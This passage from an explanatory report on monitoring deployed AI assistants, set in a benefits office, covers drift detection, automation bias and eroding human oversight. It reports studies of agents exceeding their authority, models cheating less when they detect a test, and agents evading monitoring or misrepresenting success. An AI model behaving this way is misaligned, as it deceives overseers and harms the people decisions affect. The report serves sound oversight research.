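The threshold of 20 still has drawbacks. With 250 working days in a year, the office has roughly a one in three chance of at least one false alarm in the first year, and 300 offices using the same test would have about 115 false alarms a year in total. A real rise would lead to about 40 extra refusal recommendations before the alarm, and a smaller rise, to 22 a day, would take about 35 days to detect. An office with only 20 claims a day would need a week to collect each batch of 100, so its delay would be ten weeks instead of ten days.

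Medical studies show that the choice of threshold matters. *KAISEN* (2026) monitored clinical risk models for a growing gap in error rates between patient groups. It tested three thresholds on 48 runs with artificially added drift, and none detected the drift in every run. Monitoring missed drift in one patient group but raised almost no false alarms there, while in another group it raised false alarms but missed no drift. The paper recommends no default threshold, because a hospital has to weigh the clinical harm of delay against the work of investigating false alarms. It also notes that a strict threshold makes the average detection delay look too short, because the average excludes runs in which the drift is never detected.

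*Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) reports better results, with few false alarms and a short delay. Both studies had the advantage of a known starting point for the drift, which a hospital lacks. Real drift may also be less abrupt.

The test is more informative when applied to errors than to refusals, which may rise because more applicants are ineligible rather than because the assistant is worse. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes applying it to errors in hospitals where one AI system grades the work of another. Clinicians check a random sample of cases, and a cumulative sum tracks how often they disagree with the automated grades. For example, if an AI scribe started leaving follow-up instructions out of medical notes while its automated scores held steady, only the clinicians' checks would reveal the problem.

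The paper doesn't recommend switching the automated grader off as soon as disagreement rises. If the grader blocks unsafe outputs or flags urgent cases, switching it off could remove a safeguard, so the hospital should first make sure the fallback works.

### Rerunning the same test cases

Rerunning a fixed set of test claims helps show whether the assistant or the incoming claims have changed. If refusals have risen but the assistant handles the test claims as well as before, the cause is probably the new claims. If it also does worse on the test claims, something about the assistant has changed.

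Suppose the office has 200 fictional claims and experts have agreed on the answers. The assistant got 190 right at approval and gets 180 right now. The office should compare the results claim by claim, because the totals don't show how many answers changed in each direction. If 14 claims went from right to wrong and 4 went from wrong to right, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Testing the two totals as if they came from different claims would give about 6%, which many people would treat as inconclusive.

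The tests must use the assistant as officers use it. An assistant with persistent memory can pass every test with an empty memory and still give bad advice with a full one. The office should run the set once with an empty memory and once with a copy of the live memory. If only the second run gets worse, the stored remarks are the likely cause. The supplier shouldn't have the test claims, or it could tune the assistant to them. When the law changes, experts have to revise the affected answers, but the office should keep the unaffected claims so that it can compare results over several years.

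Tests can be quick enough to run often. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a customer service agent whose developers ran batches of 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes and found several changes for the worse before customers encountered them. However, the simulation replaced any tool that could change records with a mock version, so it did not test the effects of real tools and stored information. A similar test of the benefits assistant could show whether it drafts the right letter, but not whether that letter reaches the applicant.

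A test set can also come from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI's Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations from an existing model, removed everything after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They measured how often the new replies contained various kinds of misbehaviour, used those rates as forecasts, and compared them with actual use after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments.

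For kinds of disallowed content whose frequency changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, against 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. Across all 20 categories of misbehaviour, the simulation was right 84% of the time. It was less accurate at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. Its worst forecast, for a form of cheating called calculator hacking, was 1.7 cases per 100,000, while the actual rate was 35.2.

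Williams and colleagues also found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Changes in system prompts and in what people asked may each explain part of this. A single measurement at approval is a poor guide to how a deployment will behave throughout its life, so the office should measure the normal range over several weeks before it sets thresholds.

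### Agents that go beyond the task

An agent can also misuse permissions it legitimately has. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents do this when no attacker is involved. In the paper, "authorization drift" means an agent exceeding its authority within a single task, so it can happen even if nothing has changed since approval. Checking the list of permissions for changes would not detect it, because the list stays the same throughout.

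They define an agent's authority as a boundary with four parts, B = (D, T, S, H). In the benefits office, an assistant could cross each part as follows:

- **Data (D):** it opens medical records for a claim that depends only on income.
- **Tools (T):** it sends a letter that it was only supposed to draft.
- **Scope (S):** it also reassesses the claim of the applicant's sister.
- **Time (H):** it keeps checking the applicant's account after the decision.

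A run counts as drift if the agent crosses the boundary at least once while pursuing the user's goal. The boundary depends on the task's rules and on what a professional would consider appropriate, so an action may cross it even when software permissions allow it.

The Authorization Drift Benchmark contains 648 tasks in seven areas, including finance, security and office work. Each task is supposed to give the agent a permitted way to finish and a tempting shortcut that exceeds its authorization. For example, an agent drafting a follow-up email already has the contact details it needs, but it could improve the draft by searching a manager's mailbox. The information its tools return makes the extra step seem natural but contains no instruction to take it.

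Cao and colleagues ran 13 models, for a total of 25,207 runs. A rule-based check compared the agents' actions with a list of known violations, and another language model judged whether they had completed the task. These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Completed the task | Drifted | Completed it without drifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
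| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.7% | 16.8% | 53.3% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

The six models that completed at least 90% of the tasks drifted in 43% to 61% of runs. Models that drifted less also completed fewer tasks, and Llama-4-Maverick mostly avoided drift by failing to complete them. The mid-sized Ministral-3-14B succeeded without drifting most often, so an office that compared only completion rates would choose the wrong model by this measure. Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, since the largest Qwen model drifted less than much smaller ones.

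On 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one run finished without drift, so drift was usually avoidable. When one of the three models with the highest drift rates drifted on a task at all, it did so in about 83% to 86% of its runs on that task. Repeating a test a few times should therefore reveal most of this drift.

Collecting too much data was the most common kind of drift for nearly every model and tended to happen early in a run. Models took on extra scope and time later, and used unauthorised tools last. An office could therefore limit how many records the assistant opens at the start of a claim, and separately check that it stops when the claim is finished.

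Making an agent plan its work before acting cut the drift rate of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 61% to 8%. But among the runs without drift, the share that completed the task fell from 94% to 23%. Someone who monitored only the drift rate would see a large improvement and miss the fall in task completion.

The benchmark is a stress test and doesn't estimate how often agents drift in ordinary use. A task normally qualified only if trial agents crossed the boundary in at least two of eight runs, which favours drift. One of the two trial models was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which later had the highest drift rate. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found much lower rates in 8,600 real coding sessions, with severe cases of evading monitoring in around 2% of sessions and severe cases of misrepresenting success in about as many. These are different behaviours, so the figures aren't directly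 comparable, but they are a reason not to apply the benchmark's 43% to 61% to a real office.

Some of the benchmark's tasks may also be flawed. A person audited 20 tasks and found that 70% had a workable permitted path and 70% had valid success criteria. Because the sample was small, the true share of workable tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. If some tasks had no permitted path, the benchmark counted drift that agents couldn't avoid. But the rule-based check misses violations that the designers didn't anticipate, which would make the rates too low. The tasks also exclude teams of agents and memory that lasts across sessions, and newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 may behave differently.

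The method is more useful to a benefits office than the percentages. The office could write 50 test claims, list the records and tools each claim needs, and give the assistant access to others that look useful but are unnecessary. Rerunning these claims every month would show whether the assistant had started to open more files.

### When every agent passes but the team fails

Approving each agent separately doesn't establish that they will behave safely together. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to a single agent and to a team of agents running on the same model. No agent was hostile, and all worked toward the same goals.

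In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to detect at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the detection goal meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if the software discharged everyone else at $500 each, the average would be $1,445.

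The team's manager divided the work into eight parts, and eight programmers each built one. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the sepsis detection rate of the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's, which would mean missing about 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

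The same models ranked differently on another task, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. An office can't predict a team's behavior from one agent's behavior or from the team's results on a different task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, which psychologists first studied in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency. Agents in a team tested the finished software less often than a single agent did, so they found fewer of its dangers. When they did find one, they were less likely to fix it, and some treated it as another agent's job. Across all models, the single agent's safety score on the sepsis task was about 24 points higher than the team's. Adjusting for whether anyone had tested the software, found the harm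 and tried to fix it reduced the difference to about 4 points, which was no longer statistically significant.

This is good evidence for the explanation on the sepsis task, though another language model labelled the behaviour and the adjustment can't prove what caused the gap. On the news task, the same three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped in some cases. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a designated safety lead, an agent responsible for the finished system and able to change any part of it. Even this closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6 on the news task. The study used only Claude models and goals selected to conflict, so the gap may be smaller where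 an agent doesn't have to sacrifice anything for safety.

The benefits office's payslip, eligibility and letter agents could likewise each pass their own tests while none of them checks whether a missing payslip has caused a wrong refusal. The fixed test set should therefore run from the payslip to the finished letter. The office should also rerun it whenever it divides the work among agents differently, even if the agents stay the same.

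### When the model suspects a test

All these comparisons are valid only if the approval tests measured the system's normal behaviour. If the model behaved differently because it detected the tests, the baseline was wrong from the start.

In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, based on tests of models before their release (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. An earlier AISI paper, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), explains that test results are harder to interpret when a model often considers whether it is being tested, because its good behaviour may not carry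 over to real work.

*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that leading Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

Recognising a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them its correct purpose or an incorrect one shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might continue despite a warning that it would respect in real use.

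A small experiment found a clearer effect in a newer model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice describes the results as very tentative, and the task was unusual.

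If a similar gap existed in a real deployment, it could look like drift. An office that approved an assistant based on the 7% figure might later measure 34% and conclude that the assistant had become worse, when the only difference was that the assistant no longer had a sign that it was in a test. The opposite error is more dangerous, where the office reruns the same recognisable tests every month, gets 7% every time and concludes that nothing is wrong.

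Tests based on real cases are harder for a model to recognise. In the study by Williams and colleagues, models showed signs of suspecting a test about as rarely in simulated deployments as in real use, and much more often in traditional tests. An office can check its own test set by showing the model pairs of claims, one test and one real, with personal details removed, and asking which is the test. If the model is right about half the time, it can't easily tell them apart. If it is nearly always right, the test claims need more realistic details, such as spelling mistakes and missing documents. AISI's case study uses a similar comparison. However, a model that can spot a test when asked won't necessarily consider whether it is being tested during ordinary work.

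*How we measure alignment* (2026) explains that OpenAI combines fixed tests, monitoring during use and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour, because each has weaknesses. A benefits office could do something similar by recording a second baseline from the first month of real work. During that month, officers would decide each claim before seeing the assistant's recommendation, and experts would examine the disagreements. At 100 claims a day, this would give the office about 2,000 real cases to compare with later months. The office could still miss rare failures, because even if the assistant made no serious error in those 2,000 cases, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 670.

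## Why does human oversight weaken over time?

An assistant that behaves exactly as it did at approval can still become more dangerous if the officers who check it start to miss its mistakes. Oversight often weakens first in the implicit controls, because nobody is responsible for protecting safeguards that were never written down. This rarely starts with a decision to reduce oversight.

### Safeguards that nobody decides to remove

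Approvals tend to rely on slow manual steps, on staff who could do the task unaided, on informal second looks and on limited volume.

Slow manual steps give people time to notice things. An officer who copies an applicant's income from three payslips into a form may see that the employer changed in March. If the office buys software to fill in the form and save six minutes of typing, the officer no longer reads the payslips and may miss the change.

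Officers who can assess a claim without the assistant can recognise a bad recommendation and take over if the assistant fails. Ordinary turnover gradually removes this control. If 15% of officers leave each year, regardless of experience, and every replacement learns the job with the assistant, then after five years only 44% of officers will ever have worked without it.

Informal checks by a second person can disappear when the way people work changes. An officer with an odd claim used to ask the colleague at the next desk, and the clerk who put letters into envelopes sometimes spotted a refusal addressed to someone who had died. Those checks stop once officers ask the AI assistant instead and the letters go out electronically. Second checks also become less independent when everybody sees the same AI output. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection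 in children*, agreement between radiologists rose from 0.52 to 0.74 per examination when they used the tool, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of that rise may be because they were right more often.

When the same number of reviewers handle more cases, they have less time for each one. Ten officers who each work 450 minutes a day can spend an average of 45 minutes on each of 100 daily claims. If drafting gets faster and managers raise the target to 300 claims, the average falls to 15 minutes, even though the rule still requires an officer to check every claim.

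### Three accounts from safety research

Safety researchers began explaining declines like these long before offices used language models. Three especially influential accounts differ on what changes and why nobody stops it.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the *normalisation of deviance* in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of why NASA launched a space shuttle with a known fault. A group sees a result that its own standards treat as a warning. It investigates, finds a reason to accept the result, and nothing bad happens. The accepted result then becomes the standard for judging the next one, which may be slightly worse. This can happen even when people hide nothing and follow every procedure for accepting a risk. In the benefits office, the assistant might cite a repealed provision in January. Officers find that the new provision gives the same outcome and record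 the error as a known fault. In June the assistant cites another repealed provision. This error changes the payment by a few euros, but the officers attribute it to the known fault as well.

Jens Rasmussen's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997) describes work as movement within three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe performance. Managers push work away from economic failure and staff look for ways to do it with less effort, and both pressures move it towards the boundary of unsafe performance. People feel the cost and the workload every day, but they often can't see that boundary until they have crossed it. Several layers of defence can hide it further, because someone who skips one check sees no bad result as long as the other checks work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) draws on Rasmussen's paper for its framework for human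 oversight, in which reviewers work within wider layers of management, organisations, regulators and government.

In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook studied how American fighter jets came to shoot down two American helicopters over Iraq. He used the term *practical drift* to describe how local practice departs from written rules. Written rules often fit daily work badly, so each team adapts them in ways that make sense locally. This can go on harmlessly for years while the teams have little to do with one another. It becomes dangerous when they suddenly depend on each other, because each team assumes that the others still follow the written rules. For instance, officers might stop opening payslips for renewals because most renewals are unchanged. A year later, the payments department might drop its own income check because, according to the manual, officers have already done one.

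| Account | What changes | Why nobody objects | What would help the benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaughan | What the group counts as a warning | Each exception resembles one it has already accepted | An outsider compares current faults with the original standard |
| Rasmussen | How close the work comes to being unsafe | The savings are visible and the lost margin isn't | More time per claim, and a measure of the remaining margin |
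| Snook | The gap between written rules and practice | Each team's shortcut works locally | Someone watches the work and tells other teams what really happens |

All three could operate in the same office at once. But these accounts are based largely on accidents and on work in other industries, and they don't predict how fast the checking of an AI system will decline, which would require measurements of the people who do it.

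### How readily people follow wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), how strong the bias is and how long it lasts appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

Of the medical studies reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found the largest effects. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and saw a suggested category for each, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced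 readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These results don't carry over to a real clinic, because the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

People can also become less careful when a system raises no alert. In an eye-tracking study Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to flag, their median sensitivity was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. The study was small, and its designers had deliberately included many AI errors.

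Language models can mislead doctors too, including those trained in AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group given error-free advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. About 70% of participants used the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

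Every physician in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course reduced the effect. The trial also had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from good AI advice raising the other group's scores.

People who can do a task well without AI seem somewhat less likely to follow its mistakes. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a 2026 simulation in which radiology residents chose the right management for breast cases in 84.0% of 150 assessments when the AI's risk estimate was right and in 67.3% of another 150 when it was wrong. Early-stage residents accounted for the decline, while advanced residents performed about equally well either way. An office that loses its experienced assessors may therefore lose the people least likely to follow a bad recommendation.

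These experiments all included far more AI errors than a good system would make. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a crossover trial with a more realistic error rate, in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. AI assistance corrected 477 wrong diagnoses, while pathologists abandoned a right diagnosis for the AI's wrong one in 12 readings.

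Pathologists switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in only 12 readings, mainly because the AI was so rarely wrong. It made an error in 120 readings, and in 81 of those the pathologist ended up agreeing with the AI but had also been wrong without it. That leaves at most 39 readings in which the pathologist had been right unaided, so the 12 switches are at least 31% of them. If the AI's error rate rose, pathologists who switched that often would pass on many more of its mistakes.

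People don't always defer to AI more than to each other. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared how second readers responded to a first opinion from an AI and from a human. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. Overall accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8% against 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold.

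### Whether checking gets worse with practice

Most of these experiments were short. They show how people respond to wrong advice, but oversight erodes over months, and far fewer studies have followed the same reviewers for that long.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 11,429 reviews made over seven months by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. Between the first and last tenth of the reviewers' experience, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. A simpler comparison of each person's earlier and later reviews gives a smaller rise in approvals, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less so.

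The typical size of the agents' submissions hardly changed, so smaller submissions don't explain the weaker oversight. Reviewers also weren't becoming more lenient in general, because approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June.

However, the agents may have improved, and the study has no direct measure of the quality of their code. Yu and colleagues see the drop in comments as a sign of habit, because a reviewer with well-founded trust would approve more code but inspect it just as closely. But reviewers mostly comment when they find something to say, so better code would draw fewer comments even from an equally careful reviewer.

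A test by Anthropic avoids this problem because the testers faced a known error. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes 1,053 paid testers working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can ask for permission before it runs a command. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the command in one request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the dangerous command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

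The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and they weren't risking their own files. People who got through 50 requests may also have been faster and less careful from the start. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing manual approval with an automatic check. Even so, 13.6% is so low that manual approval would be a strong safeguard only if owners were several times as careful with their own work.

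### What happens to unaided skill

Officers who rarely assess claims themselves may lose the ability to do it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now point these out on the screen.

In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the three months after. Sánchez reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

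This is an observational comparison of two periods, so the AI may not have caused the decline. The patients may have differed in ways the adjustment didn't cover, detection rates may vary with the season, or something else at the centres may have changed. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss would last.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used the software. They counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

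| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced group while they had it. Neither group's results without AI differed significantly between the first phase and the last, but the trial can't rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study.

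The studies may both be right, because they measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on some patients when they worked without it on others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the software is gone. The Polish situation is more relevant to an office that plans to keep its assistant, because its officers would have to step in when the system is down and they are out of practice.

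### Can fewer approvals mean better oversight?

A supervisor who approves every trivial step may be too tired or bored to notice an important one. On this view, a person who approves fewer steps and watches for trouble is using their attention better, so a fall in approvals does not weaken oversight.

The best evidence that human oversight weakens over time comes from Anthropic's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026). New users of Claude Code approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions. The share rose to more than 40% among experienced users, at around 750 sessions according to The Decoder's *ai agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent before it stops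 or the user stops it.) Anthropic concludes that users switch from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong.

People also interrupted more often on complex tasks, as they should if they direct their attention well. The company's later data also suggests that they do, since users approved 97% of requests to run a single command but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. Plans are more meaningful to review than single commands, although users may reject a plan because they want something different rather than because it is dangerous.

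There are several reasons for caution. Someone who approves every action in advance has little need to interrupt, so interruptions would rise with automatic approval even if users paid no more attention than before. The experienced users may also be different people from the typical newcomer. The data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. On Anthropic's programming interface, which other companies use to build their own agents, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones.

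The interruption rate doesn't measure how many harmful actions people stopped. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, ten of them harmful. If people who approve every action catch 13.6% of the harmful ones, as in the test with planted commands, they will stop one or two. Someone who lets the agent run and catches three has done better with far less effort. But frequent interruptions may catch nothing harmful if they are only to change the colour of a button. The objection is therefore correct that a fall in approvals doesn't prove that oversight has weakened, but nobody has yet shown that interruptions catch more harmful actions than approving each action does.

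The strategy also depends on being able to undo the agent's actions. A programmer can usually restore an earlier version of the code. Only 0.8% of the agent actions Anthropic examined on its interface appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A benefits decision is much closer to that email than to a code change. Officers could reasonably spend less time reviewing simple renewals and more on difficult claims, but they have to finish the review before the decision letter goes out.

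### Measuring how well people check

Gaube and colleagues define oversight as effective when it makes harm less likely and less severe. An office can't easily count harms that it failed to notice, so it has to measure the checking itself.

Review time is the easiest measure to collect, but the office has to record the right interval. In the code review study, the median time between a submission and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours even as comments fell, but that figure includes the time the code spent waiting in a queue. A benefits office should record how long the payslips and the legal text were open on the officer's screen. If the documents take four minutes to read and an officer approves a third of claims within one minute, the officer can't have read all the documents for those claims. A longer time is weaker evidence of reading, since an officer can open a file and leave the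 desk.

The overrule rate, the share of recommendations that officers reject, is even easier to misread. In the following example, two offices each process 1,000 recommendations, and for simplicity their officers never reject a correct one.

| | Good assistant, attentive officers | Poor assistant, inattentive officers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 120 |
| Share that officers catch | 90% | 15% |
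| Recommendations overruled | 18 | 18 |
| Overrule rate | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Wrong decisions that go out | 2 | 102 |

The overrule rate is the assistant's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that officers catch. We therefore can't tell from the 97% approval rate in Claude Code alone whether users review the agent's actions carefully. The rate could be high because the agent makes few errors or because users miss many of the errors it makes.

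An office can measure the catch rate directly by planting errors. If the second office plants 40 wrong recommendations and officers catch 6, the catch rate is 15%. Dividing the 1.8% overrule rate by 15% gives an estimated error rate of 12% for the assistant. With only 40 planted errors, this estimate is rough. The true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 29%, which puts the assistant's error rate between about 6% and 25%. Even a 6% error rate would be a serious problem.

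Tracking a decline takes more planted errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 60%, the office needs about 32 planted errors in each period it compares. For a fall from 90% to 80%, it needs about 200. If it plants one a day among 100 real claims, each period must last six or seven weeks to detect the larger fall and about ten months to detect the smaller one.

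The planted errors should resemble the assistant's real mistakes, including omissions, since people may be especially bad at noticing what a system failed to flag. Staff should know that the office plants errors, but not in which claims. The office also needs a reliable way to withdraw every planted refusal before it reaches an applicant. Planted errors should also be rare, because officers who encounter one in every ten files will check more carefully than they normally would.

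The accuracy of overrules is also worth checking. In the fracture study, radiologists were right in 76 of the 86 instances in which five or more of them disagreed with the AI. A benefits office could likewise have an expert review a sample of overruled recommendations. If officers overrule as often as they did last year but are now right only half the time, their judgement has declined.

### What helps

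Few countermeasures have been through a proper trial. The strongest result in favour of one comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the six recommendations contained serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a score and a traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

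The traffic light was based on the average rating from three other language models. This is a sensible way to direct attention, but the doctors may have partly shifted their trust from one AI to three others. A green light on a wrong recommendation could make them less careful than no light at all. The benefit may also be smaller when far fewer than half of the recommendations are wrong, and people might get used to the lights, as they do to permission requests.

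Another approach is to let the AI withhold its prediction when it is uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduced the harm among clinicians overall but increased false negatives, in which they missed a condition that was present. In a benefits office, officers might similarly treat the absence of a warning as a sign that the claim is in order. The screen should therefore display a notice that the assistant has not assessed the claim, instead of a blank space.

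Explanations are a weak remedy. Sánchez warns that a persuasive explanation written after the fact can increase a doctor's trust without helping the doctor tell whether the AI is right. Training alone is not enough either, judging by the results of the 44 trained physicians, although nobody knows how an untrained group would have done.

Yu and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, rotating reviewers, auditing long runs of approvals, and showing reviewers their own approval trend next to later defects. Auditing long runs would produce many false alarms where the system is good. In the office with the reliable assistant, an attentive officer approves 98.2% of recommendations, and so has about a 40% chance of approving the next 50 in a row. An audit would work better if it looked at the files behind the run as well as its length.

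If Rasmussen is right about workload, the most direct remedy is to give officers more time or fewer claims, because no cue on a screen will help an officer who has 15 minutes for a check that takes 25. This remedy costs more than an on-screen traffic light, and the studies of nudges and withheld predictions didn't test it.

To maintain officers' unaided skill, the office could have them decide a few claims in full before they see the assistant's recommendations. The evidence for this is indirect. Experienced readers resisted wrong advice better, and the Polish doctors may have lost some skill while they used AI. If the office handles 100 claims a day, deciding 5 of them unaided at 45 minutes each would take less than four hours of staff time a day. If the office compared officers' independent decisions with the assistant's recommendations during the assistant's first month of use, these claims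 would let it continue the comparison.

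## What happened when controls eroded in regulated fields?

Four cases from aviation, road transport and health insurance help show what organisations do with their safeguards over several years. Experiments can measure how often a reviewer misses a planted error, but they reveal little about this longer-term behaviour. The evidence from the four cases is uneven. Official investigators examined Boeing's 737 MAX and Uber's test car in detail, while the account of Cigna's claim reviews comes mainly from journalists and a lawsuit. In 2026 the US road safety regulator was still investigating crashes of Tesla cars with driver assistance software.

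### Boeing: an automatic function that gained power

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, certified the first Boeing 737 in 1967 and the 737 MAX in March 2017. The MAX has larger engines, which Boeing had to mount further forward and higher because the old design sits close to the ground. In that position, the engines could push the nose up when the plane was already climbing steeply, which risks a stall. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moves the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. MCAS, which is conventional automation rather than AI, acts when a sensor measures too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

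In July 2015, Boeing's requirements limited MCAS to moving the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees, and it operated only at higher speeds, in conditions airline flights rarely meet. Boeing also assumed that pilots would immediately correct any unwanted movement.

The following March, test pilots found that the plane handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, more than four times the original. MCAS used only one of the plane's two sensors at a time and could activate more than once, so a single faulty sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a more cautious version that Boeing had built earlier for an Air Force tanker. That version had less power,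 used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation. Pilots could switch it off by pulling back on the stick.

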